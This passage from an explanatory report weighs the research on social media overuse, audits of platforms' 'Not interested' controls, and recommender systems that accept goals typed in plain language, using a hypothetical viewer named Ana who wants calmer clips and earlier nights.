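It is unclear how far these figures apply today. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became widespread. Participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, although the estimate rises when the researchers reweight the sample to resemble the American population. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and fewer would probably have done so without that help.

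The 31 per cent figure doesn't show which parts of a feed are responsible, either. Allcott and colleagues distinguish between features that people enjoy enough that they would choose more of them tomorrow and features that make people want to limit tomorrow's use. Both kinds increase viewing time, but a platform could tell them apart by checking whether users loosen or tighten their limits after a new feature arrives.

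### What happens to mood

The same experiment provides some evidence on whether less use makes people feel better. The payments raised an overall index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. The limits raised it by 0.04, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. People mainly reported better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

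Both treatments did reduce habits that people associate with addiction, such as using the phone for longer than intended and losing sleep because of it. Ana would care most about the lost sleep, but participants reported it themselves, and losing less sleep to a phone is not quite the same as sleeping better.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment on mood, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They offered 27 per cent of them $150 to leave the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to leave for one week, so that the groups differed mainly in how long they stayed away. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks.

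Here are the results beside those of the smaller experiment and an earlier one on Facebook. The indexes differ, so the comparison is approximate.

| Treatment | Improvement in wellbeing or mood (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Payment to cut social media use for three weeks | 0.09 |
| Access to a tool for setting limits | 0.04, not significant |
| Four weeks off Facebook, earlier experiment | 0.09 |
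| Six weeks off Facebook instead of one | 0.060 |
| Six weeks off Instagram instead of one | 0.041, not significant after correction |

A gain of 0.06 standard deviations would move a person in the middle of the distribution from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. In a review that the researchers cite, the average psychological intervention produced a gain of 0.27 standard deviations. People who take a break from Facebook could reasonably expect to feel a little better, but a break would be a poor substitute for treatment.

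The Instagram result is less certain than the Facebook one. On its own, it would pass the usual test of significance, with a 0.016 probability of seeing such a large difference by chance if there were no effect. But the researchers examined dozens of outcomes, and correcting for this raised the probability to 0.14. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) emphasised the corrected figure when the study circulated on social media. The paper reports both figures and acknowledges that the corrected one misses its own significance threshold. The Facebook result remained significant after the correction.

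Phone data showed that people who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. The Instagram trial therefore compared Instagram with the apps people used instead, which makes it closer to a test of different content than of less use. It doesn't show what happens when someone spends more time offline. Ana, for example, could delete her video app, spend the same two hours on another app, and be just as tired the next day.

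The effects may have been larger in some groups than the averages suggest. Analysis suggested that people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram one, but the researchers had not planned those comparisons. Their participants were adults willing to leave the platform for the money offered, they knew they were in an experiment, and the election may have affected their mood. Five extra weeks may also be too short, and leaving while one's friends stay may have a different effect from leaving together.

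Khambatta and colleagues asked how readers felt about one article, and Milli and colleagues asked about emotions after single posts. Neither experiment followed people long enough to tell whether a feed that better matches users' reflective preferences would improve their mental health.

### Is it addiction?

Sceptics can build a good case from the addiction researchers' own data. Social media addiction is not a recognised disorder in the DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual. About 42 per cent of the participants in the 2020 experiment didn't want to change how much they used their phones, and only 19 per cent thought their phones made their lives worse. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about 22 cents a day. That comes to roughly $20 billion a year for the whole United States, while estimates of the benefits a single platform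 gives its users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. People's mood also hardly changes when they cut back.

Some unwanted use may also have little to do with self-control. Bursztyn and colleagues, whose work the 2026 brief discusses, found that people can value a platform when everyone else uses it and still prefer a world without it. A student who stays on Instagram because her friends arrange everything there is making a sensible choice in a bad situation. A time limit would cut her off from her friends and leave that situation unchanged.

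The economic definition does not depend on a diagnosis or on mood. It predicts that people will seek to restrict their own future behaviour, and participants did. They might have set limits at first to please the researchers, but their use was still lower six weeks after the last survey, when they no longer had that reason. The average loss is small, but it could still be large for the minority who overrun by more than 100 minutes a day. People can also get a great deal from a service and still wish they used it less.

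That answers the objection to the behaviour better than the objection to the word "addiction", which suggests illness and serious harm. These experiments found little harm to mood on average, but they did find that many people use social media for longer than they want to and will accept help in stopping.

Sceptics also point out that most phones already offer time limits and few people use them. But those limits tend to be buried in settings menus, and most let the user carry on with a tap, so their low use is poor evidence that people don't want a limit they can't easily override.

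## Audits of "Not interested" buttons with automated accounts

TikTok and YouTube already give Ana a control for her content goal. She can mark a clip "Not interested", although on TikTok she has to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video to find the button. Many users doubt that the button works. One woman with obsessive compulsive disorder, whose feed kept bringing up her symptoms, complained that "just clicking 'not interested' doesn't seem to work anymore", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025).

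Her complaint can't settle the question, because nobody knows what her feed would have shown if she hadn't clicked. To make this kind of comparison, researchers use automated accounts, also known as sock puppets. One account watches a single topic until the feed fills with it, then signals that the interest is over, while a matched account does something else. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes that audits with human participants are hard to scale and don't allow such comparisons.

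### Three phases on TikTok

In May 2026, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues reported in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* how TikTok responds when an interest ends. They chose cooking as a fairly harmless topic, fitness because it can promote unrealistic bodies, and sports betting because it can encourage addiction. They ran the experiment five times per topic, with new accounts each time, and each run had three phases of 200 videos.

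In the first phase, an account searched for the topic, watched the first 25 results and then scrolled through 200 videos in its main feed. It watched every video on the topic to the end and skipped the rest within two seconds. A language model classified videos as on or off topic using their descriptions, hashtags and creators' profiles. The cooking and betting accounts each got 89 videos on their topic out of 200, and the fitness account got 76. Accounts that skipped everything got 17 cooking videos and three on each of the other topics.

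The researchers then copied the viewing history onto several new accounts. In the second phase, two copies skipped every video on the topic. Two others watched each one to the end and then marked it "Not interested". In the third phase, one account from each pair carried on as before, and the other went back to watching.

Before the full experiment, Kaplan and colleagues tried the signals on cooking alone and included two copies that never stopped watching.

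| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos as a share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The button cut the number of cooking videos from 122 of 400 to 19 of 400. The lower count was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no interest in cooking.

In the steering game, a click has no effect if the user still watches every clip. The TikTok accounts watched every cooking video before pressing the button, yet cooking videos almost disappeared from their feeds. TikTok's system apparently gives more weight to a press of the button than to a full viewing.

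In the full experiment, the button led to significantly fewer videos on the topic than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs (three of five for cooking, three of five for fitness and four of five for betting). In the other five runs, skipping worked about as well.

### After a lapse

Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when an account that had gone back to watching got significantly more videos on the topic than its twin, which was still signalling disinterest.

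| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

The statistical test was strict. If the twin got 10 cooking videos out of 200, the other account needed at least 25 to count as having relapsed, so twice as many would not have been enough. The button may also have had a better record simply because an account can only go back to watching videos the feed still offers, and after 200 videos of "Not interested" the feed offered fewer of them.

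Relapse matters for Ana because she will sometimes lapse, for example by skipping game clips all week and then watching them until midnight after a bad day. She would call that a slip, but her viewing record would look the same if she had changed her mind. After automated accounts skipped videos on a topic, TikTok's feed returned to that topic within 200 videos in 11 of 15 runs.

Those accounts did more than slip, though, because they watched every video on the topic throughout the third phase. A person who did that might well have changed her mind again. The period of disinterest was also short, since Ana would get through 200 videos in less than an evening at her old pace of 240 clips a night. The experiment doesn't show whether one night of watching the topic again would undo months of consistent skipping.

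A Washington Post analysis, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, used data from real users to estimate roughly how a single clip affects later recommendations. The Post collected the TikTok histories of nearly 900 Americans, covering 14.8 million videos. Its reporters counted the videos on a topic that each user received in the 50 before and the 50 after a given clip, then compared clips people had watched almost to the end with clips they had skipped. On average, it took 1.3 skips to undo the effect of watching one video about cats or politics, and 2.2 skips for one about mental health.

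If these effects are additive, a user has to skip more than 57 per cent of cat videos, or more than 69 per cent of mental-health videos, to see fewer of them. The analysis gives no figure for game clips. If their threshold is in that range, Ana would see more and more of them even if she skipped half of those that appeared.

Amy Russell, one of the users in the analysis, went through a change much like Ana's. Videos about ADHD led her to seek a diagnosis, which she says changed her life for the better. She then wanted the videos to stop, but scrolling past them didn't seem to help. Laura Edelson, who worked with the Post on related research, suggested that mental health videos may be hard to get rid of because people want them only sometimes. TikTok called the method incomplete and said it did not reflect how its system works. The analysis is also observational, so whatever led someone to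 watch or skip a video may also have affected what they were shown next.

### Two opposite verdicts on YouTube

Liu, Wu and Resnick had already tested YouTube's buttons in 2022, with very different results. For *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), they used 140 automated accounts and four topics: the alt-right (a far-right movement), campaigning atheism, the political left and the political right. Each account watched 40 videos on its topic, for up to half an hour each, then repeated a single action 40 times to get rid of the topic. The researchers recorded the top ten home page recommendations before and after.

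Watching had raised the topic's share of the home page to between 20 and 37 per cent. Pressing "Not interested" reduced that share by an average of 88 per cent, more than any other action. It also reduced videos from similar channels where the accounts had never pressed the button. "Don't recommend channel" removed nearly all videos from the channels concerned, but other channels on the same topic still appeared. The averages are rough because each combination of topic and action is based on only five accounts and 50 recommendations.

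Real users had much less success. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports a study of 22,722 volunteers by the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined whether pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or none. Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations were too similar to the rejected videos. Mozilla reported what share of these bad recommendations each kind of feedback prevented.

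| Control | Cut in the topic's share of the home page (Liu and colleagues) | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 88% | 11% |
| Remove from watch history | 77% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 49% | 43% |
| "Dislike" | 30% or 45%, depending on which videos the account disliked | 12% |

The raw rates behind Mozilla's percentages are shares of the video pairs that the assistants assessed. In the control group, 39 per cent of these pairs were bad recommendations, compared with 35 per cent in the group whose button sent "Not interested". Tubefilter (2022) mistakenly reported these figures as shares of participants who received bad recommendations. The rates are high because the researchers deliberately included many high-risk pairs. *Meager and inadequate*, the report's chapter on the experiment, estimates that only about 2.3 per cent of all pairs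 in the control group were bad.

The number of presses probably explains much of the disagreement. Liu's accounts repeated one action 40 times on one topic, usually within six hours. In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the 6,147 volunteers who rejected at least one video rejected about five each over almost seven months, on whatever subjects annoyed them.

The volunteers also kept watching what they liked. If someone rejected a horror clip and then watched three more, YouTube had good reason to recommend another, but Mozilla would have counted that as a bad recommendation. Ricks and McCrosky acknowledge that later viewing may have justified some recommendations they counted as bad.

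The studies also measured different parts of the site. Mozilla's overall figures combine the home page with the sidebar beside a video, where it found the controls slightly less effective. Liu and colleagues found that no control had a significant effect in the sidebar. They suggest that sidebar recommendations depend more on the video playing than on the user's earlier actions. If so, a user who keeps opening videos on an unwanted topic would probably see more of them in the sidebar, even after using the controls.

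It is harder to explain why "Not interested" came first in one study and last in the other. Perhaps blocking a channel works after one press, while "Not interested" needs many presses across several channels before the system treats the whole topic as unwanted. That would fit both results, but neither study tested it. Ana is more like the volunteers than the automated accounts. She would press the button a few times, forget about it for a week and still watch some game clips, so the 88 per cent figure is a poor guide to her results.

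### Who knows about the button

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and weighted the answers to represent American users. About 44 per cent did not know the "Not interested" button existed, and 65 per cent did not know about "Don't recommend channel". Nearly everyone knew about "Dislike", one of the weaker controls in both studies.

Among people who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83 per cent had used it to try to stop them. They rated its effectiveness 3.4 out of 5 on average. The high rate of use among people who knew about the button suggests that such controls are little used partly because they are hard to notice.

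Mozilla's extension added a button that let some volunteers give feedback on a YouTube recommendation in one click, while YouTube's own controls take at least two. Volunteers with the button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for those without it. The difference was not statistically significant because a few people gave very large amounts of feedback. Without those people, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant. The button did not reduce how much people watched.

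### Feeds that pick up distress

The stakes are higher for someone who wants to stop watching videos about despair than for someone who is tired of cooking videos, but audits of despair content have mostly measured how quickly a feed starts recommending more of it.

For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a researcher posing as 13-year-olds in France ran three TikTok accounts by hand, rewatching videos about sadness or mental health and skipping everything else. Within 20 minutes the feeds were almost entirely mental-health videos, up to half of them sad or depressive. In under three hours, all three accounts had received videos expressing suicidal thoughts.

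Amnesty then ran 12 automated accounts, with help from two of the researchers behind the TikTok audit. The software replayed parts of one account's history and collected the recommendations that followed. When sad videos that the account had watched made up 4.9 per cent of the history, almost 13 per cent of the new recommendations were sad videos. When they made up 7.6 per cent, 16 per cent of the new recommendations were sad videos.

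Amnesty describes this as TikTok multiplying sad content, but the history also included all the videos the account had skipped. Sad and mental-health videos were almost the only ones it hadn't skipped, so any feed that responds to watch time would have increased their share.

*AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025), a small study, suggests that feeds respond to harmless interests in much the same way. Its software used one account per subject, liking TikTok videos that matched the subject and skipping the rest. The account that liked pet videos was shown about three times as many of them as a comparison account that only scrolled, and the account that liked sports videos was shown twice as many. Liking sad videos on any subject made no clear difference, perhaps because TikTok personalises by topic more than by mood.

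Combining sadness with mental health did change the feed. After about 125 videos, the account had received twice as many sad mental-health videos as the comparison account. The software then scrolled past the next 50 videos without liking any, but the ratio still rose to three by the end. This result comes from a single account.

Blocking a search term doesn't necessarily keep related videos out of the feed either. In June 2025, TikTok blocked searches for a hashtag associated with extreme thinness. The feed still showed videos promoting eating disorders to a test account run by the advocacy group Media Matters, according to the group's article *TikTok threw my account down a pro-eating disorder rabbit hole* (Little, 2026).

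Neither Amnesty's accounts nor Le's pressed "Not interested", so they don't show how well the button works on distressing content. Amnesty also commissioned a poll of 1,000 people in France aged 13 to 25. Some 69 per cent had tried to avoid toxic content on social media, but only one in five said they had succeeded.

### How the accounts differ from Ana

The automated accounts in these audits had short histories. Kaplan's accounts had acquired their interest in cooking over a few hundred videos, while Ana's feed has records on about half a million videos. An interest with such a long history may be much harder to remove.

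The accounts also applied the same rule to every video. They never failed to press the button or kept watching a clip they should have rejected, which probably made the controls look more effective than they would be for Ana. But Kaplan's accounts had one interest and did not replace it, which made the controls look less effective because the feed had no new interest to adapt to. Ana would be watching pottery lessons as well as rejecting game clips, so her feed might change faster. Auditors have begun to use AI agents to run accounts, and these agents could perhaps imitate someone with several interests and occasional lapses.

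Platforms change, and they try to detect automated accounts. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier results were hard to reproduce and soon went out of date. TikTok banned five of the study's accounts towards the end of the study and 15 more afterwards. Likes and follows were missing from the records of most of the study's accounts, as they were for ordinary accounts used only through the website. An audit run through the website could therefore show no effect from a signal because TikTok never recorded it. Kaplan and colleagues used the mobile app, but tested it at only one point in time.

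Audits with automated accounts measure only what the feed contains, not how it affects a user's mood or sleep. Every account in Kaplan's experiment scrolled through all 200 videos in each phase, regardless of which buttons it had pressed. A feed that stopped showing Ana game clips but kept her up until one in the morning with pottery lessons would count as a complete success by this measure.

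## Trials of feeds that accept goals stated in words

A "Not interested" button lets Ana reject one clip at a time, but the system has to infer what was wrong with it. Writing a sentence would let her say what she wants instead. Language models can turn ordinary wording into instructions for a recommender, and several large platforms began to accept such requests during 2026.

### What the platforms offer

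Threads, Meta's text-based social network, launched "Dear Algo" in February 2026. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that a user writes a public post beginning with "Dear Algo" and says what she would like to see more or less of. At launch, Threads adjusted her feed for three days. She could also repost another person's request to apply it to her own feed. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said that each request needed approval first and that posts shown because of it carried a note saying so.

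Threads has since added private requests, and a request can now last one, three or seven days. A Malayalam report in Siraj Daily (2026) lists a newer Threads feature, "Your Algo", alongside similar controls on Instagram and TikTok. The Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026) reports that Threads changed its algorithm in October to favour users' preferences.

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" lets users name topics they want to see more or less of. It reached the main feed in June, but users still could not ask for more posts from the accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Meta brought the feature to Facebook in October, where it covers the main feed and short videos (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). TikTok has sliders for broad topics such as sport and travel, and YouTube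 began testing a feed that responds to typed prompts in late 2025.

These controls change what the feed shows. Meta's *User Control*, a list of settings updated in March 2026, puts "Your Algorithm" and "Dear Algo" under customising the feed and the time settings under a separate heading. "Daily Time Limit" reminds users when they have spent a chosen amount of time on an app, and "Sleep Mode" silences notifications during chosen hours. Ana would have to enter her two goals in different places, and neither time setting would stop the feed at 11 pm.

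### From Ana's sentence to her feed

Engineers at Meta described how Threads handles a request in August. Suppose that Ana's video app worked the same way, and that she typed: "More pottery lessons and calm clips, fewer game clips, and nothing after 11 pm." The system in Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dear Algo*, would process her request in five steps:

1. **Interpretation.** A language model breaks the sentence into separate wishes and marks each one as positive or negative. It also gives each a type, such as topic, language, location or freshness. Pottery lessons and calm clips are positive, and game clips are negative.
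2. **Matching.** The system looks up each wish in a fixed vocabulary, which it also uses to label posts. "Pottery" probably has an entry. "Calm" might match "relaxing", or nothing at all.
3. **Planning.** The system combines the matched entries into a logical expression, such as "pottery and not games". It can split a request into several plans and merge the results. Ana needs this, because a single plan for "pottery and calm" would find only calm pottery lessons.
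4. **Retrieval.** The system runs the plans on the available posts. It can run them again as new posts arrive without having to reinterpret the sentence.
5. **Ranking.** A language model may check a short list of results for relevance. The results then go to the ranker that the platform already uses.

The first two steps would probably drop the 11 pm rule. None of the types Wang and colleagues name covers the hour when someone is watching, since freshness refers to the age of a post. When a plan contains something the system can't carry out, the system either does nothing or falls back on its usual method.

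The last step could also defeat Ana's content goal. In the invented scores used earlier, the existing ranker gives a game clip 46 points and a calm clip 22. If Ana's request removes game clips from everything the ranker considers, calm clips come first. If it removes them only from the results that the request itself retrieved, game clips retrieved in other ways will still outrank the calm ones. Wang and colleagues don't report how much weight a request gets relative to predicted engagement.

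### What Meta measured

The paper reports a precision of 94.4 per cent for an automatic checker, a language model that labels each post as relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant to a request. The researchers asked people to label 300 pairs of requests and posts without seeing the model's answers, and 296 pairs were usable. The model had labelled 89 of those posts relevant. People labelled 84 of the 89 relevant and the other five partly relevant.

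A post that passes the check therefore usually fits the request, but the check also rejects some posts that fit. Results scaled up from the sample to all 48,876 records suggest that about three-quarters of relevant posts pass. Wang and colleagues accept this because an irrelevant post accepted for a lasting request can lead to repeated unwanted recommendations, while wrongly rejecting a post only reduces the user's choice.

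Two raters gave the same relevance label only 68 per cent of the time, and a seventh rater settled 178 of the pairs. Precision was 86 or 88 per cent when the ratings were combined in other ways.

The researchers tested the relevance check in the fifth step by randomly dividing each request's candidate posts between a route with a language model reranker and one without. Over the first three days, the automatic checker labelled 2.80 per cent of posts from the reranked route as irrelevant, compared with 4.78 per cent from the other. Both routes responded to the same request, so the test measures the benefit of adding the reranker, not of Dear Algo over an ordinary feed. When the researchers compared posts from the same session, the difference shrank to 0.27 percentage points and was not statistically significant.

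In another test, the system had to fill 20 places from a fixed pool of posts. The full system found 7.73 strong matches on average, compared with 5.58 when it searched with the user's original words. Interpreting the request helped, but more than half the places still went to weaker matches or stayed empty.

Wang and colleagues compared how much people used Threads in the week before and the week after a request. They counted each hour of the day in which someone was active as one session.

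| How the person made the request | People | Sessions, week before | Sessions, week after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a public post | 40,376 | 37.26 | 39.63 | 6.36% |
| Reposted someone else's request | 47,412 | 35.98 | 37.47 | 4.15% |
| Made a private request | 43,608 | 22.45 | 24.39 | 8.61% |

The trial had no comparison group, so the requests may not have caused the increase. People may be more likely to try a new feature when they are already becoming more interested in the app. The rate at which users reported posts did not change significantly.

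People who made private requests were active in about two more hours a week afterwards. That might be a sign of satisfaction for someone who wants better posts. But if the requests caused the increase, it would be bad news for Ana's time goal, because she wants to be asleep, not picking up her phone two more times a week.

Wang and colleagues call for a trial that would give a clearer answer by randomly switching stored requests on or off while keeping the available posts and the ranker the same. The main outcome would be whether people got what they had asked for, with app use as a secondary outcome. To cover Ana's case, the trial would still need to count going to bed on time as part of what she asked for.

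### How much weight a request gets

A system can understand a request perfectly and still give it too little weight to matter. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, make this weight explicit by adding the request to the ranking formula:

score = engagement score + *w* × fit with the request

Fit predicts how satisfied the user would be with an item, given her request, and *w* is its weight. Like any term added to Ana's formula, fit affects the ranking only if its weight is large enough. If fit is 0.9 for the calm clip and 0.1 for the game clip, the game clip still ranks higher unless *w* exceeds 30.

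Platforms usually choose weights like *w* by testing versions on their users. A platform that judged the versions by watch time would have a reason to keep *w* low. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could instead let users set the balance.

The researchers' main technical contribution is a way to predict, with little computation, how well an item suits a request. A large platform has billions of items, too many for a language model to read and judge for each request. The researchers had language models write requests and judge films against them, which produced 220,000 examples for training two smaller models. One turns a request into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for an item. Multiplying the two lists together gives the predicted fit. The platform can prepare the items' lists in advance, so a new request needs only one run of a model. This makes it practical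 to search the whole catalogue for suitable items, instead of just rearranging a feed that already consists of game clips.

Carroll and colleagues give "I do not want to see political content after 8pm" as a request their method could handle, provided the system knows the time. Ana could ask for no game clips after 11 pm in the same way. Asking for nothing at all after 11 pm would not change the order of her feed, because every clip would fit the request equally badly. The researchers also mention setting a minimum fit score. The feed could then stop when it ran out of acceptable clips, although they did not test this.

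The first test of the method was a simulation using pairs of people from the MovieLens film ratings. The goal was to make one person's recommendations resemble the other's. Filters for genre and decade closed much of the gap. Adding typed requests, which a language model wrote and revised, closed roughly 30 to 45 per cent of the remaining gap.

The researchers then recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each user spent eight minutes looking for films with only the filters and eight minutes with both the filters and typed requests.

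| Measure | Filters only | Filters and typed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of control, out of 7 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences, out of 7 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Recommended films they had already seen | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films they marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

All the differences were significant except the last. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the method gave people more control without reducing engagement, but a study of 19 people could easily miss a moderate change. Marking a film "Interested" also takes only a second, whereas Ana's feed measures how long she watches. The researchers gave the request a weight of 0.995 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a commercial platform might give it less.

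### Knowing what to ask for

Ana's request for a "calm" feed is vague. "Calm" could mean slow, quiet, cheerful or free of arguments, and she may not realise this until a silent video of surgery appears in her feed. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "articulation gap". People want custom feeds, but they don't foresee the choices involved in describing one.

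Their solution is to have a language model interview the user. It asks what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, and finally what tone and qualities the posts should have. It offers examples and asks how much each answer matters. One person had asked for news about "my community", and the interview established that this meant northeast Ohio. The interviewer might ask Ana how she wants to feel after watching, and she might then mention sleep, which she left out of her original sentence.

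The researchers tested this with 400 Americans. Everyone first described in writing a feed they would like. Half then did the interview, and the other half wrote a second description using written instructions that covered similar points. The system built two feeds of Bluesky posts for each person, one from each description. Participants rated 20 posts from each feed and said which feed they preferred.

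| Source of the second feed | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

In the interview group, the share of posts people liked rose from 50 per cent in the first feed to 56 per cent in the second, and the share they disliked fell from 28 to 22 per cent. The written instructions made no significant difference, so putting better advice on a settings page may not help much. People who did the interview also felt less frustrated than those who followed the instructions, though frustration was low in both groups.

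More detail sometimes made a feed worse. Some participants found the interview feed repetitive. One who had asked for *Star Wars* posts got fewer of them from the second description than from the first, because the extra requests diluted the main one. If Ana asked for calm, beginner-level lessons in hand-built pottery with no background music, the system might find three and fill the rest of the feed with poor matches. Popowski and colleagues suggest that a better system would notify users when it couldn't find enough good posts.

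The interview also seems to have made people more demanding. They gave lower ratings to posts based on their first description than the other group did, perhaps because they had thought harder about what they wanted. If so, a user who reflects more may get a better feed but like it less. The study took about 40 minutes, so it doesn't show whether people would still want the same feed a month later.

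### When the request runs out

A request that expires after a few days leaves the user's old profile largely intact. Suppose Ana's request works perfectly and she watches only calm clips while it lasts. If each record in her profile loses half its weight every 30 days, as in the earlier example, records of her old habits still make up most of the profile when the request expires.

| Length of request | Old habits' share if she watches two hours a day | Old habits' share if she keeps to 30 minutes |
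|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 98% | 99% |
| 3 days | 93% | 98% |
| 7 days | 85% | 96% |

A feed that relied on this profile again would return to game clips. Ana could renew the request, but at two hours a day she would need ten three-day requests in a row to reduce her old habits to half the profile. If she kept to her 30-minute limit, she would need 24.

Requests that expire quickly suit someone who wants more posts about a tournament, and they limit the damage from bad wording. They work less well for Ana, whose wish to protect her sleep has no end date.

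Hayes told Technology Magazine's readers that they could make the change last by engaging with a lot of the requested content, so that the main algorithm learns from it. Social Media Today also expected that a temporary change could become more permanent this way. Lasting changes therefore still depend on behaviour. If Ana asks for pottery lessons at breakfast and swipes past them at midnight, the main algorithm learns that she doesn't want them.

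*BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for building Bluesky feeds that ignores behaviour altogether. A user describes a feed, and a language model suggests accounts, searches and other sources, along with rules for what to include or leave out, all of which the user can edit. A language model then scores each post from 0 to 10 against the rules and removes those that score zero. The user also chooses how much relevance, recency and popularity affect the order.

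Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Independent raters checked posts from 14 of the feeds. They judged 70 per cent of the posts relevant and thought 7 per cent should have been left out under the user's own rules. Fifteen of the 36 feeds had instructions to filter something out, often to protect the user's wellbeing. For example, one participant wanted to avoid "outrage-farming content".

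Some participants said they were relieved that their behaviour no longer shaped the feed. They could like or reply to a post without worrying that they would get more of the same. With Bonsai, users don't have to give up clips they enjoy to send the right signal, as they do in the steering models. If Ana watched one game clip on a bad night, it would not affect the next day's feed.

### The effort of keeping a feed on course

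A feed that doesn't learn from behaviour relies on its user to keep it up to date. Four of Bonsai's participants put a lot of work into their feeds and thought it was worthwhile. Five were satisfied with their first attempt and made few changes. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either stopped using it or built another. One participant wanted more control but also wanted to "continue to be lazy in my social media experience".

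The participants were all regular Bluesky users, all but one were academics, and five already used custom feeds, so they probably had more patience for such tools than most people. Ana would have to maintain her feed late in the evening, when she is tired and the next clip is already playing.

In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried to reduce this effort by asking the questions within the feed. Compass is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. In the paper's example, a viewer much like Ana watches several game clips, realises that they have drawn her in, and dislikes one. Compass then offers to add video games to a list of things to avoid. It also asks about clips when it can't determine whether they match one of the user's wishes, and periodically summarises what the user has been watching.

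If clips that match a user's "See More" wish make up less than 6 per cent of the feed over 48 hours, Compass finds some and plays and likes them in a background tab, which YouTube's algorithm treats as a sign of interest. YouTube's records therefore come to include clips the user never watched. Compass can also insert matching clips into the feed directly, and it deletes clips that match an "Avoid" wish.

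Eight people used Compass, and seven used a simpler version in which they had to open a settings page to change a wish or start another round of background viewing. Everyone could complete up to five half-hour sessions over ten days.

| Average per person | Compass | Settings page |
|---|---|---|
| Clips that matched a "See More" wish | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Watch time spent on those clips | 58.7% | 21.0% |
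| Changes to an existing wish | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Rounds of background viewing | 21.5 | 5.9 |

The figure of 0.14 is one change by one of the seven people. Another forgot the system was there, describing it as "out of sight, out of mind". Both groups created about the same number of wishes, so the settings page did not stop people from getting started, but they rarely went back to it.

Compass also did far more background viewing and inserted 107 clips directly. Barua and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in the feeds to the background viewing, so the extra reflection may have contributed little. The Compass feeds were well matched from the start and stayed that way, while the other group's feeds began as much poorer matches and partly caught up. A system that asked people for their wishes once and then kept acting on them might have done nearly as well.

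The two groups did not differ significantly on content that people wanted to avoid, probably because both versions deleted clips that matched an "Avoid" wish. The result therefore provides little evidence about how well such filters work, and filtering is half of what Ana wants.

The study provides even less evidence about her time goal. The researchers set the length of the sessions, so they couldn't test whether Compass helped people stop. Participants who used it gave somewhat higher ratings for scrolling with a purpose and for time well spent, but neither difference was significant. Participants' wishes were mostly about topics, and few concerned compulsive use or the pace of the feed, even though Compass included summaries meant to encourage broader reflection. Barua and colleagues think that questions inside a feed draw people's attention to whatever is on the screen. If so, Compass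 would be more likely to ask Ana about the game clip than about the time.

The sample was small and came from a university. Participants agreed not to watch YouTube on the same account outside the sessions. Compass runs only on a computer, while Ana watches on her phone in bed.

El Malki and colleagues warn that platforms could engage in "user agency theatre" by keeping their existing algorithms and offering controls that few people use and that change very little. Launch announcements can't show whether a control fits this description, but the trial that Wang and colleagues propose could. Outside researchers could also test whether a control changes the feed by giving two automated accounts the same viewing history and typing a request into only one of them.

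### Goals that are uncomfortable to write down

Typing a goal can reveal more about a user than watching clips does. Social Media Today noted that when Dear Algo launched, requests were ordinary posts that a user's followers could see. A user might not mind telling followers that she likes pottery, but she might not want colleagues to know that she can't stop watching videos at night. A request for fewer dieting or betting videos could reveal a serious problem.

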